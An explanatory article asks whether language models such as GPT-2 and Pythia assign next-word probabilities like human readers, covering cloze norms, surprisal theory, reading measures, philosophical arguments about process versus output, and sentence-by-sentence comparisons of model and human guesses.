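# Do Language Models Predict Human-Like Next Words for the Right Reasons?

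## Human guesses, model probabilities and how they are measured

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. People can also predict what comes next. A reader who stops mid-sentence can usually say how it might continue, and different readers often give the same word. Psychologists have collected such guesses since the 1950s to measure how predictable a word is, and many now use probabilities from language models instead.

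Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, asked about a hundred people over the internet to complete the sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a ...". 43% wrote "hive", 19% "swarm", 9% "bee", 8% "nest" and 6% "wasp". A few wrote "sting" or "hornet", and about 1% wrote "disease". Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, ran the same fragment through several language models and listed the five most likely continuations for each. Results for three of those models appear below beside the human answers. The numbers after "Pythia" (160 million and 2.8 billion) are counts of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

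| Rank | People | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hive | bee | swarm | swarm |
| 2 | swarm | swarm | bee | bee |
| 3 | bee | hive | new | h |
| 4 | nest | black | pest | was |
| 5 | wasp | bad | h | colony |

GPT-2's top three words are the same as the people's, but in a different order. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) suggests that two of the odder entries, "h" and "was", are possibly the first pieces of "hive" and "wasp". "Black", "bad" and "new" make sense if a noun follows them. The human participants saw a blank in place of the last word, so they knew that their answer had to finish the sentence, but the models were given only the words before the blank.

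The overlap between the lists is compatible with two explanations. The model's computation may resemble what a reader does in understanding that a man is afraid of bees and that the next word should name something he could run into. Or it may be that "hive" and "swarm" occur near "bees" in a lot of text, and that a program tracking only this would produce much the same list.

### Two ways of arriving at a probability

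A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and Pythia have vocabularies of roughly 50,000 tokens. From the tokens of the context *c*, the model computes a score *s* for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w | c) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v))

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one, and each is above zero. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the model's parameters over billions of examples to raise the probability of the token that came next in each one. Jacobs and colleagues point out that these probabilities are not guaranteed to match how likely each word really is in its context, though researchers often assume they do.

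When the vocabulary splits a word into more than one token, the word's probability is calculated by multiplication. If "hive" is split into "h" and "ive", its probability is the probability of "h" multiplied by the probability of "ive" given "h". Many studies use only the first token's probability. Jacobs and Grobol do so, partly because the models' vocabularies contain 50.4% of human answers as whole words. For the other answers, this method can only overstate the probability, because the probability of "h" also includes that of every other word that starts with that token.

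The human figure comes from the cloze task, which Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953 as a way to measure how readable a text is. Participants see an unfinished sentence and supply a word. The cloze probability of a word is the share of them who supplied it:

P_cloze(w | c) = (number of answers that were w) / (number of all answers)

Peelle and colleagues collected at least 100 usable answers for each of 3,085 sentences, and told participants to type the first word that came to mind, not the most interesting one. They corrected spelling and merged variants by hand, which takes some judgement. For example, their published table lists "beehive" (4%) separately from "hive" (43%), but a researcher who merged the two would report 47%.

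A model produces a full distribution over its vocabulary for every context, while each person gives one word. A cloze probability of 0.43 therefore describes a group. To treat it as the strength of a reader's expectation, a researcher has to assume that all participants draw their answers from the same distribution, which Jacobs and colleagues call a strong and usually implicit assumption. The probability would also be 0.43 if 43 out of 100 people could think only of "hives" and the others never thought of it.

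The cloze task also measures unlikely words poorly. With 100 answers, the smallest share above zero is 0.01, and any word that nobody gave gets zero, whether it is absurd or just slightly too rare to turn up. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example of "I purchased a ...", where "banana" is surely likelier than "cassowary". They estimate that a cloze experiment would need many millions of participants to measure the difference between two such rare answers. A model assigns a probability to both words, though human expectations may not be as finely graded as those probabilities. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, also caution that answering a cloze question may draw on different mental processes from those behind the rapid expectations people form as they read.

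### Surprisal and surprisal theory

Researchers who relate probabilities to reading usually convert them to surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. With base 2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and halving the probability adds one bit.

| Probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.01 | about 6.6 |

Based on the cloze figures, "hive" has a surprisal of 1.2 bits after the bees fragment and "disease" has 6.6 bits. The average surprisal of all the answers to a sentence is its entropy, which measures how much people disagree. Entropy is 2.66 bits for the bees sentence and 0.48 bits for "The baby's face puckered when she ate something ...", where 94% of participants wrote "sour".

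Surprisal theory holds that the effort of processing a word grows in proportion to its surprisal:

difficulty(w) ∝ −log P(w | c)

John Hale proposed this in 2001, and Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived it from a general account of comprehension in which a reader considers several interpretations of the unfinished sentence at once, each with a probability. A new word rules out some interpretations, and their probability passes to the rest. Levy measures the effort of this update by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and proves that it equals the surprisal of the new word. Suppose that four interpretations are equally likely, at 0.25 each, and that the next word fits only two of them. The word's probability was 0.5, so its surprisal is one bit. The two remaining interpretations each rise from 0.25 to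 0.5, and the relative entropy of that change is also one bit. The two measures are always equal because a new word multiplies the probability of every remaining interpretation by the same factor, one divided by the word's probability.

The logarithm matters most for unlikely words. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) describes a rival account, the facilitation view, in which readers prepare for a word in proportion to its probability. On that view, a fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.001 would make almost no difference to reading difficulty, because readers would have barely prepared for either word. Under surprisal theory, the same fall adds 3.3 bits of surprisal, so it increases difficulty more than a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 does. Researchers still dispute how much of human reading difficulty surprisal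 can explain.

Levy also argued that, in surprisal theory, a reader's mental representations affect reading difficulty only through the word probabilities they produce, which makes surprisal a "causal bottleneck". Two systems with the same word probabilities therefore make the same predictions about reading, even if they work differently inside. Levy's example is that a finding that reading times follow the frequencies of word pairs does not show that readers keep track of word pairs, because any richer process would produce probabilities that correlate with those frequencies. The same argument applies to language models, so a good match between surprisal and reading times cannot by itself identify the process behind the match.

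In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 with a Pythia model of similar size. The two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92. They also estimated probabilities at each layer, or successive stage of the computation. In Pythia, the probabilities of the words people had given rose gradually from layer to layer, whereas in GPT-2 they changed sharply at the end. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating different models' probabilities as interchangeable.

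### Measures of reading

Researchers test surprisal against human effort using records of how people read. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and the time between presses counts as the reading time. The method is simple, but readers cannot skip a word or look back as they normally would. Eye tracking lets them read naturally and records where they look and for how long. Nair and Oh use two common eye-tracking measures. First-pass duration is the time from when the eyes enter a word until they leave it in either direction. Go-past duration is the time from when the eyes enter a word until they move on to the right, including any return to earlier words.

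The N400 is a brain response measured with electrodes on the scalp. It begins about 250 milliseconds after a word appears and peaks at about 400. Kutas and Hillyard discovered it with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", where "socks" produced a larger response than "butter" did. They later found that the response shrinks as a word's cloze probability rises, even among words that all make sense. *Prediction in reading* (Wong, Reichle and Veldre, 2024) reviews this work and its limits. Experimenters often show the words one at a time for 400 to 1,000 milliseconds each, longer than the 200 to 250 milliseconds that the eyes normally rest on a word. Faces and everyday sounds also evoke an N400, so the response is not specific to language or to predicting words.

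Reading times and the N400 mostly measure how people respond to a word after they encounter it. They are evidence about prediction only under a theory, such as surprisal theory, that links how strongly people expected a word to how much effort they need to process it.

### Which models researchers test, and why

Most of the studies use GPT-2 or Pythia. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 for use in research (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained each one on about 300 billion tokens of public data in the same order. It also published 154 saved stages of each model's training. Researchers can use the public data to look up how often a phrase occurred in the training text, and the saved stages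 to check when in training a pattern appeared.

Both are base models, meaning their developers trained them only to predict text. Anyone can download them and read off the probability of every token, which commercial services often withhold. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, but had to leave out every measure that depends on the full probability distribution because OpenAI's interface did not supply it.

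Chat models pose another problem, because training a model to follow instructions changes its next-word probabilities. Kuribayashi and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 before and after such training. Its perplexity on a collection of newspaper editorials rose from 76 to 153. Perplexity is two to the power of the average surprisal, so a doubling means that average surprisal rose by one bit. Some of the change is unrelated to reading, since the tuned models tended to predict stock phrases such as "Sure, here is my answer" at the start of a sentence. Tuning had mixed effects on the fit to human reading times. Llama 2 7B fitted worse after tuning on the editorials but slightly better on a set of stories, and tuning mostly improved the Falcon models. However, the tuned models fitted reading times worse than base models of equal perplexity in 32 of 34 comparisons.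 All of the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier.

Researchers also still use GPT-2 because its smallest version fits reading times unusually well, better than GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many parameters. Liu and Mei (2026), in *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading*, found that it still did better than Llama 2 and Llama 3. *OneStop*, an eye-tracking dataset from 360 readers, includes GPT-2 surprisal for its words. If researchers pick a model because it matches human reading, the match is weaker evidence that language models in general resemble readers.

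These models are far behind the systems of late 2026. Llama 3, a 2024 model, was trained on as many as 15 trillion words by Oh and Linzen's figure, roughly fifty times as much text as Pythia. Pythia was trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, while some later models can take in millions of words at once. The systems most people now use are newer still and have had much more training beyond text prediction. They may not share GPT-2's flaws or its resemblance to human readers.

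### The phrase "right for the wrong reasons"

In research on language models, the phrase "right for the wrong reasons" goes back at least to 2019. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The programs scored well on a standard test, but on sentence pairs built so that shared words suggested the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, where chance was 50%. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge". Jacobs and colleagues applied the phrase to next-word prediction in 2024, after finding that model probabilities matched people's answers poorly from one sentence to the next.

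## What it would mean to predict for the right reasons

A language model and a group of people both continue the bees sentence with "hive" and "swarm". A researcher might conclude from this that the model gives words the same probabilities as people do, that it uses the same information, that it computes its answer the same way, or that it understands the sentence. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

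| Claim | What it means for the bees sentence | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities | The model gives "hive" about 0.43, "swarm" about 0.19, and so on | Comparing model probabilities with human answers, sentence by sentence |
| Same information | Both rely on the man's fear of meeting something, and not only on the word "bees" | Removing or reversing one cue and seeing whether people and models change their answers alike |
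| Same computation | Both build similar representations in similar steps | Causal interventions on the model's internal state; timing, errors and brain responses in people |
| Understanding | The model grasps that a man is afraid of bees | Depends on what understanding is |

Each claim can be true while another is false. A beekeeper and a city dweller may understand the sentence equally well and process it the same way, yet differ in how strongly they expect "hive" because they have read and heard different things. So a mismatch in probabilities does not prove that two processes differ. A model could also use all the cues that readers use but combine them differently. A claim that a model's predictions are "human-like" is hard to assess until the person making it says which of the four they mean.

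### Different processes, same output

Different processes can produce the same output, so a match in outputs does not establish a match in process. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and it is the main reason for caution. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, gives the example of the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program stores the last two numbers and adds them to get the next, reaching the tenth number, 55, in eight additions. A recursive program that stores no intermediate results recalculates the earlier numbers each time they are needed, and takes 54 additions. An observer would need more than the answers, such as how long each program took, to tell the two apart.

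In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a much more extreme case. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side replies sensibly. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine converses sensibly, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply in advance. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it.

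Block considers the objection that nobody could build such a machine, since by one estimate its list would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a machine need only be possible, not practical to build, to refute a definition of intelligence. That reply does not apply to actual language models, which have limited size. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 contexts of 20 tokens. The model cannot store an answer for each one, so it must have some way, possibly a crude one, of handling contexts that never came up in training.

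*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of his machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, well-chosen behavioural tests could detect a lookup table without anyone looking inside it.

To see what such a test needs, suppose that two programs learn from a text containing only "The key is", "The keys are", "The key to the door is" and "The keys to the doors are". The first program stores a table of each opening and the verb that followed it. If an opening isn't in the table, the program uses the verb that followed the opening's last word elsewhere in the text. The second program is a parser. It works out the sentence's structure to find the subject, then picks the verb that agrees with it.

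| Opening | In the training text? | Stored table | Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the door ... | yes | is | is |
| The keys to the doors ... | yes | are | are |
| The doors ... | no | are | are |
| The key to the doors ... | no | **are** | **is** |

The programs give the same answers for everything in the training text. They also give the same answer for "The doors", which is not in the training text, so testing on new sentences is not enough. The test needs a sentence for which the two methods give different answers, as they do when the subject is singular and the last noun is plural. Even then, a programmer could add "The key to the doors" to the table, and the table would pass that test too. The researcher would need another sentence of the same kind, such as "The key near the doors", to detect the change.

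### How much a match is worth

A match between a model and people is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | same process) / P(match | different process)

Suppose a model would match people with probability 0.9 if it worked as they do, and with probability 0.6 if it worked differently. A match then raises the odds that the model works as people do by a factor of 1.5 (0.9/0.6). Someone who thought this 20% likely before the match (odds of 1 to 4) should now think it 27% likely. If a model that worked differently would match with probability only 0.1, a match would raise the odds by a factor of 9.

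| Chance that a different process matches | Belief before | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 27% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 69% | 3% |

On the easier test, a mismatch changes the odds by a factor of four and a match by a factor of only 1.5, because almost any system that has learned something about English might pass.

Repeating an easy test helps less than it seems to, because the matches are rarely independent. If they were, five matches that each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by 7.6. But a model that gets through one set of ordinary sentences by relying on word frequency will probably get through the next set the same way, so the later matches add almost no evidence.

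A match is also weaker evidence when researchers have tried many models to find one that fits. Suppose 20 models all process text differently from readers, but each has a 10% chance of fitting some reading times anyway. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one fits is 88%. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues point out that researchers now commonly compute surprisal with dozens or even hundreds of models.

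The chance that a different process would match is the hardest number to obtain, because "different" covers everything from a table of word pairs to something nobody has thought of. A practical approach is to give the same test to simple systems whose workings are known. If a program that only counts word pairs passes, then passing is weak evidence that a model uses syntax. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend such comparisons, including ones between versions of one model with different parts removed. They regard a match from a single model as, at most, proof that a match is possible. They also warn that a model can fit the data well overall and still fail on the few contrasts the experiment was designed to test.

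Some very accurate models rely on the wrong information. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) discusses Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. Centaur predicts the choices of new participants better than classical cognitive models do. But in some cases it remains accurate without any information about the task by relying on regularities in the sequence of choices, which is not how participants decide. The paper also describes models trained on simulated orbits that predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned Newton's laws.

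Over 120 papers cite the Natural Stories Corpus, a collection of self-paced reading times. In May 2025 its maintainers announced that the original release had paired the times with the wrong words, one position off. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues ask why surprisal had seemed to predict the misaligned times so well. Part of the reason may be harmless, since difficulty with one word often slows readers on the next. But a test isn't very demanding if a model can pass it with the reading times of neighbouring words.

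### Marr's levels of analysis

Much of this debate uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of explanation for a system. The computational level specifies what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level specifies the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementational level specifies how physical parts carry out those procedures (Cotterell, 2026, *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*). Marr's own example was bird flight, which one can explain by the general principles of aerodynamics or by the mechanisms that make flight possible in an actual bird (*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, 2025).

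At the computational level, we might describe next-word prediction as assigning a probability to each word given its context. The stored table and the parser are different algorithms for doing this, and either could run on a laptop or, in principle, in neurons. The claim that a model computes in the same way as people is therefore about the algorithmic level, and does not require the model to have anything like brain cells.

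Marr's computational level includes the purpose of a computation, so a model that assigns the same probabilities as a reader does not quite match the reader even at that level. People usually read to find out what the writer meant, and any expectations about the next word serve that end, whereas a base model is trained for the prediction itself. Cotterell adds that researchers have to say what a model's probabilities are supposed to approximate, which could be how often words occur in a body of text or the expectations in a reader's mind. Training on text aims at the first, and only data from readers can show whether it also achieves the second.

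### Whether surprisal is neutral about representations

Levy considers it an advantage that only the word probabilities matter, because a researcher can then predict reading difficulty without first deciding which theory of grammar is correct. Suppose that one grammar has a single category of noun phrase and another separates animate noun phrases from inanimate ones. The two grammars give every word the same surprisal unless animate and inanimate noun phrases differ in how often the relevant structures occur. *Lossy-Context Surprisal* (Futrell, Gibson and Levy, 2020) calls surprisal theory "representation-agnostic". On this account, the structures in a reader's mind could be syntax trees, representations of meaning or long lists of numbers, because the formula for difficulty contains only the word and its context.

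Buxó-Lugo and colleagues reply that the formula may be neutral, but the models that supply its probabilities are not. GPT-2 and Pythia use only the words to the left, while RoBERTa learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides. Most models predict pieces of words, whereas people reading English see whole words with spaces between them. Some researchers have adjusted model probabilities to account for word boundaries, partly because this improves the fit to reading times. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that researchers cannot change the representation to improve the fit and also maintain that the representation is irrelevant. Their layer-by-layer comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia supports the same point.

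Cotterell objects that this argument "proves too much" because every test of a computational-level theory has to measure something with a particular instrument, so the same complaint would apply to all of them. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues anticipate this and say that the problem is "black box" instruments. According to Cotterell, however, they never define the term in a way that would include GPT-2 but exclude a probabilistic grammar.

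The two sides are partly talking about different things. Levy's argument is correct for systems with identical probabilities, but real models' probabilities differ. The correlation of 0.92 between GPT-2 and Pythia is high, but it leaves about 15% of the variation in one model's probabilities unexplained by the other's, and an experiment may depend on the sentences where they differ. Repeating an analysis with several models is a sensible precaution. If the conclusion changes with the model, it does not apply to surprisal in general. If it stays the same, the choice of model probably matters less than Buxó-Lugo and colleagues fear, though the result still would not show what process readers use.

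Neutrality is also harder to maintain once a theory includes human memory. In the version of surprisal theory that Futrell and colleagues propose, readers predict the next word from an imperfect memory of the earlier ones. This helps explain why a sentence such as "Bob threw the smelly trash that had been in the kitchen all week out" is awkward. By the time a reader reaches "out", the memory of "threw" may have faded, so "out" is less expected than it would be with perfect recall. Futrell and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is less neutral because the difficulty it predicts depends on what memory retains and in what form.

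### Can language models stand in for readers?

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) proposed that language models can serve as "model systems", roughly as laboratory animals do in biology. It was the main article in a long exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* on what language models can contribute to the study of language. Its case at the algorithmic level relied on convergence, the idea that systems solving the same hard problem tend to arrive at similar mechanisms.

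Resnik argues that two systems facing the same problem can't be relied on to solve it the same way. Sharks and dolphins both have to find prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Medical researchers choose animals because they already know of a mechanism the animals share with humans, not just because they get the same diseases. They prefer mice for studying tumours because mice and humans share certain cancer-related pathways, and ferrets for influenza because their lungs resemble ours. Resnik also imagines two aliens who absorb nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and argues that we would have little reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Resnik still considers language models useful as tools, for instance to estimate word probabilities within a theory that specifies the mechanism separately.

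Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, compare the enthusiasm for surprisal with psychologists' hope in the 1960s that they could explain how hard a sentence is by counting the grammatical transformations needed to derive it. That theory is now a standard cautionary tale, although some of its findings have lasted. Nair and Phillips accept that language models are good at estimating which words are predictable, but they want to know how people process those words from moment to moment, which a probability does not explain. They also point out that predictability effects in a language model can come only from probabilistic inference, while in people they may have other causes.

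In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) respond that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains they could examine freely. The comparison would show which parts of a dolphin's method are necessary for catching prey and which are just one way of doing it. They also dispute Resnik's view that language breaks down into very distinct subproblems, which would make convergence less likely. They cite evidence that people handle syntax, meaning and context together.

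The reply makes a good case for studying language models, but it doesn't establish that they work like readers. In the example, sharks are informative even though their mechanism is different. Futrell and Mahowald write that the possibility of convergence does not mean it has happened, and that models' internal analyses of sentences can be wrong. In Bayesian terms, someone who expects convergence starts with higher odds that a model and a reader share a process, and so ends with higher odds after any given match. The same data can therefore leave two careful researchers in strong disagreement until someone finds a test that a different process would be unlikely to pass.

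Their response is stronger against a different argument, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman". It holds that language models can represent only the statistics of strings because they learn from strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald answer that children learn from sounds and yet learn more than patterns of sound. They also describe two studies of models that turned statements into questions. In a 2018 study, the models learned a rule based on word order. In a 2025 study that used the same training data but a different training objective, the models learned a rule based on sentence structure. As with the table and the parser, the data fit both rules and did not determine which one a system would learn. Training on text alone therefore does not prove that a model is shallow, and researchers have to test what each model learned.

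### Understanding

People who agree on every fact about a model may still disagree about whether it understands, because they mean different things by "understand". Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns from form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is the text itself, and meaning is the relation between the text and what someone intends to communicate with it. The training data contain the text but not the intentions, so no amount of such data would supply that relation. On this view, a model that gave "hive" exactly the same probability as people do would be no closer to understanding the sentence.

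The reply about string statistics does not fully answer this objection, because a model could recover the grammatical structure of every sentence and still lack any connection to what speakers intend. It is less clear that a model could not learn this connection, since people's intentions affect which words they choose, and a system that represented those intentions would predict the words better. The argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, and not to models trained on images as well as text.

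Futrell and Mahowald take a more practical view, finding it hard to maintain that the best current models do not understand language at all, given the long and coherent conversations people have with them. Block's machine shows that conversational ability does not by definition amount to understanding. But the machine's list would have to be so large that long conversations are strong evidence that a real system is not just looking up its replies, though much weaker evidence that it works as people do.

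Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding inside the model. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
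- Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a rule that unites them.

Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. Researchers there found a pattern of internal activity, called a feature, that appeared when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, other languages or pictures. The feature was weaker for similar bridges. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and a user asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output rather than just accompanying it, but such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the feature contributes to an ordinary sentence.

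This is evidence of understanding only for those who accept that grasping connections is enough. Bender and Koller's definition also requires a link to what speakers intend. Even on Beckmann and Queloz's account, a model need not resemble a person to understand. They stress that language models, unlike people, run many dissimilar mechanisms side by side. Block similarly held that it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians are intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. A model could therefore understand a sentence without predicting its next word as a human would.

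Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside memorised passages, n-gram statistics and other shortcuts in the same model. They therefore ask which mechanism handles a given task, rather than whether language models understand in general. We can't infer from the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet why GPT-2 predicts "hive" after a sentence about bees. Even within one model, a concept may be used to complete one sentence and a memorised phrase to complete the next.

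## Comparing a model's probabilities with people's guesses, sentence by sentence

Testing whether a model's word probabilities match people's is easier than testing how the model arrives at its probabilities, because researchers can observe both sets. They need sentences with people's guesses for the next word, a model whose probabilities they can read, and a way to score the agreement.

### The procedure

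Most of these studies use the answers that Peelle and colleagues collected for 3,085 sentences. The answers came from 303 native English speakers in the United States, aged 21 to 72. Participants completed as many sentences as they liked, about a thousand on average. Psychologists wrote the sentences for experiments, so Jacobs and Grobol consider them unlikely to appear in Pythia's training text. This matters because a model could complete a memorised sentence without using the information a reader would need.

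The researcher gives the model the words before the blank and reads off the probability of each human answer, or of its first token. There are then three things to compare:

- **Values:** whether a word that 43% of people gave has a model probability near 0.43.
- **Order:** whether the model ranks the human answers as people do, from most to least common.
- **Recovery:** how many of the human answers are among the model's most likely words.

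A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For the bees sentence, GPT-2 recovers people's three most common answers but ranks them in reverse order.

Researchers usually summarise the agreement with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs of values come to a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation does the same with ranks, so it depends only on order. Both correlations can be 1 even when the values differ, for example if a model gave every word exactly a third of its cloze probability.

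### What the comparisons found

Jacobs and McCarthy (2020), in *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction*, compared three models' predictions with the Provo Corpus, for which people guessed successive words of 55 short texts. They found that the predictions and guesses corresponded closely overall, but that the models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially content words such as nouns and verbs.

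In 2024, Jacobs and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa on the much larger set of sentences from Peelle's team. All three models gave human answers too little probability, often by several factors of ten. The relation between model and human probabilities was not linear, so multiplying every model probability by the same number would not correct the underestimates. Two words with the same cloze probability in different sentences could also have very different model probabilities.

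They then used Pythia-160M to compare the ranking of words rather than their probabilities. The model ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time. For the less common answers in people's top ten, it gave the word the same rank as people did, or a higher one, only 9% of the time. In general, it ranked common answers too low and rare ones too high. It did best on sentences where nearly everyone gave the same one or two words.

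In the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, which has norms for 619 German sentences, the most common answer had an average cloze probability of 0.46. A participant picked at random would therefore have given the most common answer 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the small model. The comparison is rough because the sentences are different, but one person's answer seems to predict the group's most common answer better than this model's most likely word does.

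The model's most likely words also included few of the answers people gave. Jacobs and colleagues checked the model's 40 most likely words for each sentence, because few sentences drew more than 40 different human answers. No sentence's list contained more than ten of the human answers. Their counts imply an average of between five and six, out of the roughly 18 different answers people gave per sentence.

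The researchers also tested whether the model's words at least resembled the human ones in meaning. They used Pythia's internal representations of words to cluster three groups of answers separately: those given only by people, only by the model, and by both. Clusters based on one group described the other groups poorly, so the researchers concluded that human and model answers are not aligned in meaning either. This evidence is weaker than the rest because putting the shared answers in a separate group removes the agreement from the other two, which would make those two look different in any case.

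Within the Pythia family, Spearman's correlation with human answers rose with model size, but it stayed below 0.5 and improved little beyond 410 million parameters. In Pythia-160M, the correlation levelled off about a third of the way through training. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues later obtained 0.452 for the same model, and agreement again varied widely from one answer to the next.

Jacobs and Grobol used the same sentences in 2026. Their best model was a version of Pythia-2.8B trained on text with duplicate documents removed. Its probabilities had a Pearson correlation of 0.492 with cloze probabilities, so a straight line would account for about 24% of the variation. The Spearman correlation was 0.485. On average, the model's probabilities were close to the human ones for words that only 1% of people gave and for words that everyone gave, but lower in between. For example, words with a cloze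 probability of 0.75 had an average model probability of about 0.25.

Since most probabilities in such data are close to zero, Jacobs and Grobol repeated the analysis with log-odds:

log-odds(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds spread out the small values. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by only 0.009, but their log-odds are −4.6 and −6.9. The model's log-odds and people's log-odds rose together, with a slope of 0.244. Exact agreement would give a slope of 1.

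The two papers interpret similar results very differently. In 2024, Jacobs and colleagues concluded that models are generally "right for the wrong reasons" and that their probabilities may not depend on the same kinds of predictive process as people's at all. In 2026, Jacobs and Grobol wrote that the match "can be impressive" and that the shortfall in the middle of the range seems to be miscalibration, a common fault in neural networks. They emphasised that larger models fit better, partly because they rely less on n-gram statistics, and suggested that people may not choose words purely in proportion to how strongly the words come to mind. The best rank correlation was below 0.5 in both papers, so it is worth checking how much of the gap between models and people has a harmless explanation.

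### Noise, scoring and the blank at the end

One harmless explanation would be that 100 or so answers per sentence are too few. The standard error of a cloze probability *p* based on *n* answers is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.75 and n = 100, the standard error is about 0.04. A model probability of 0.25, which is an average over many words, is more than eleven standard errors away, so sampling error can't account for the gap.

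Repeated measurements agree with this. The Munich researchers collected answers from one group who heard the sentences and another who read them, and the cloze probabilities of the most common answers correlated at 0.95 between the groups. Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026), in *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, examined how many answers are needed to estimate entropy, a measure of how much people disagree about a sentence. They repeatedly drew answers that Peelle's team had collected, in random order, and recorded how many it took for the estimate to settle. For 90% of the sentences, 81 answers were enough, and sentences on which people mostly agree needed as few as 20.

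The definition of "settled" is fairly loose, though. It allows the estimate to keep rising by up to 0.005 bits per answer, which would add half a bit over another hundred answers if the rise did not slow down. The estimate keeps rising because new rare answers keep turning up, and the counts for rare answers are very noisy. If a word's true probability is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that nobody in a group of 100 gives it and a 26% chance that two or more people do, so the order of the rare answers is largely luck. Even a model that matched people's true probabilities exactly would not reach a rank correlation of 1, so 0.485 is a better result than it looks. A fairer benchmark would be how well one half of the participants predicts the other half.

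Noise is less likely to explain the order at the top of the list. "Hive" led "swarm" by 24 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.5, so a new group of participants would very probably put "hive" first again.

The scoring method can't explain the shortfall either. Scoring only the first token can overstate a word's probability but never understate it, so scoring whole words could only widen the gap in values. But the method can change the ranking, because a word that starts with a common token may score higher than a more probable single-token word. Jacobs and colleagues considered this distortion negligible because most human answers were single tokens. Jacobs and Grobol later found that only about half are, so some of the disagreement about ranking may come from the scoring.

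The position of the blank accounts for part of the shortfall. The people knew that their word had to end the sentence, but the models lacked this information and gave some probability to words such as "black", which left less for "hive".

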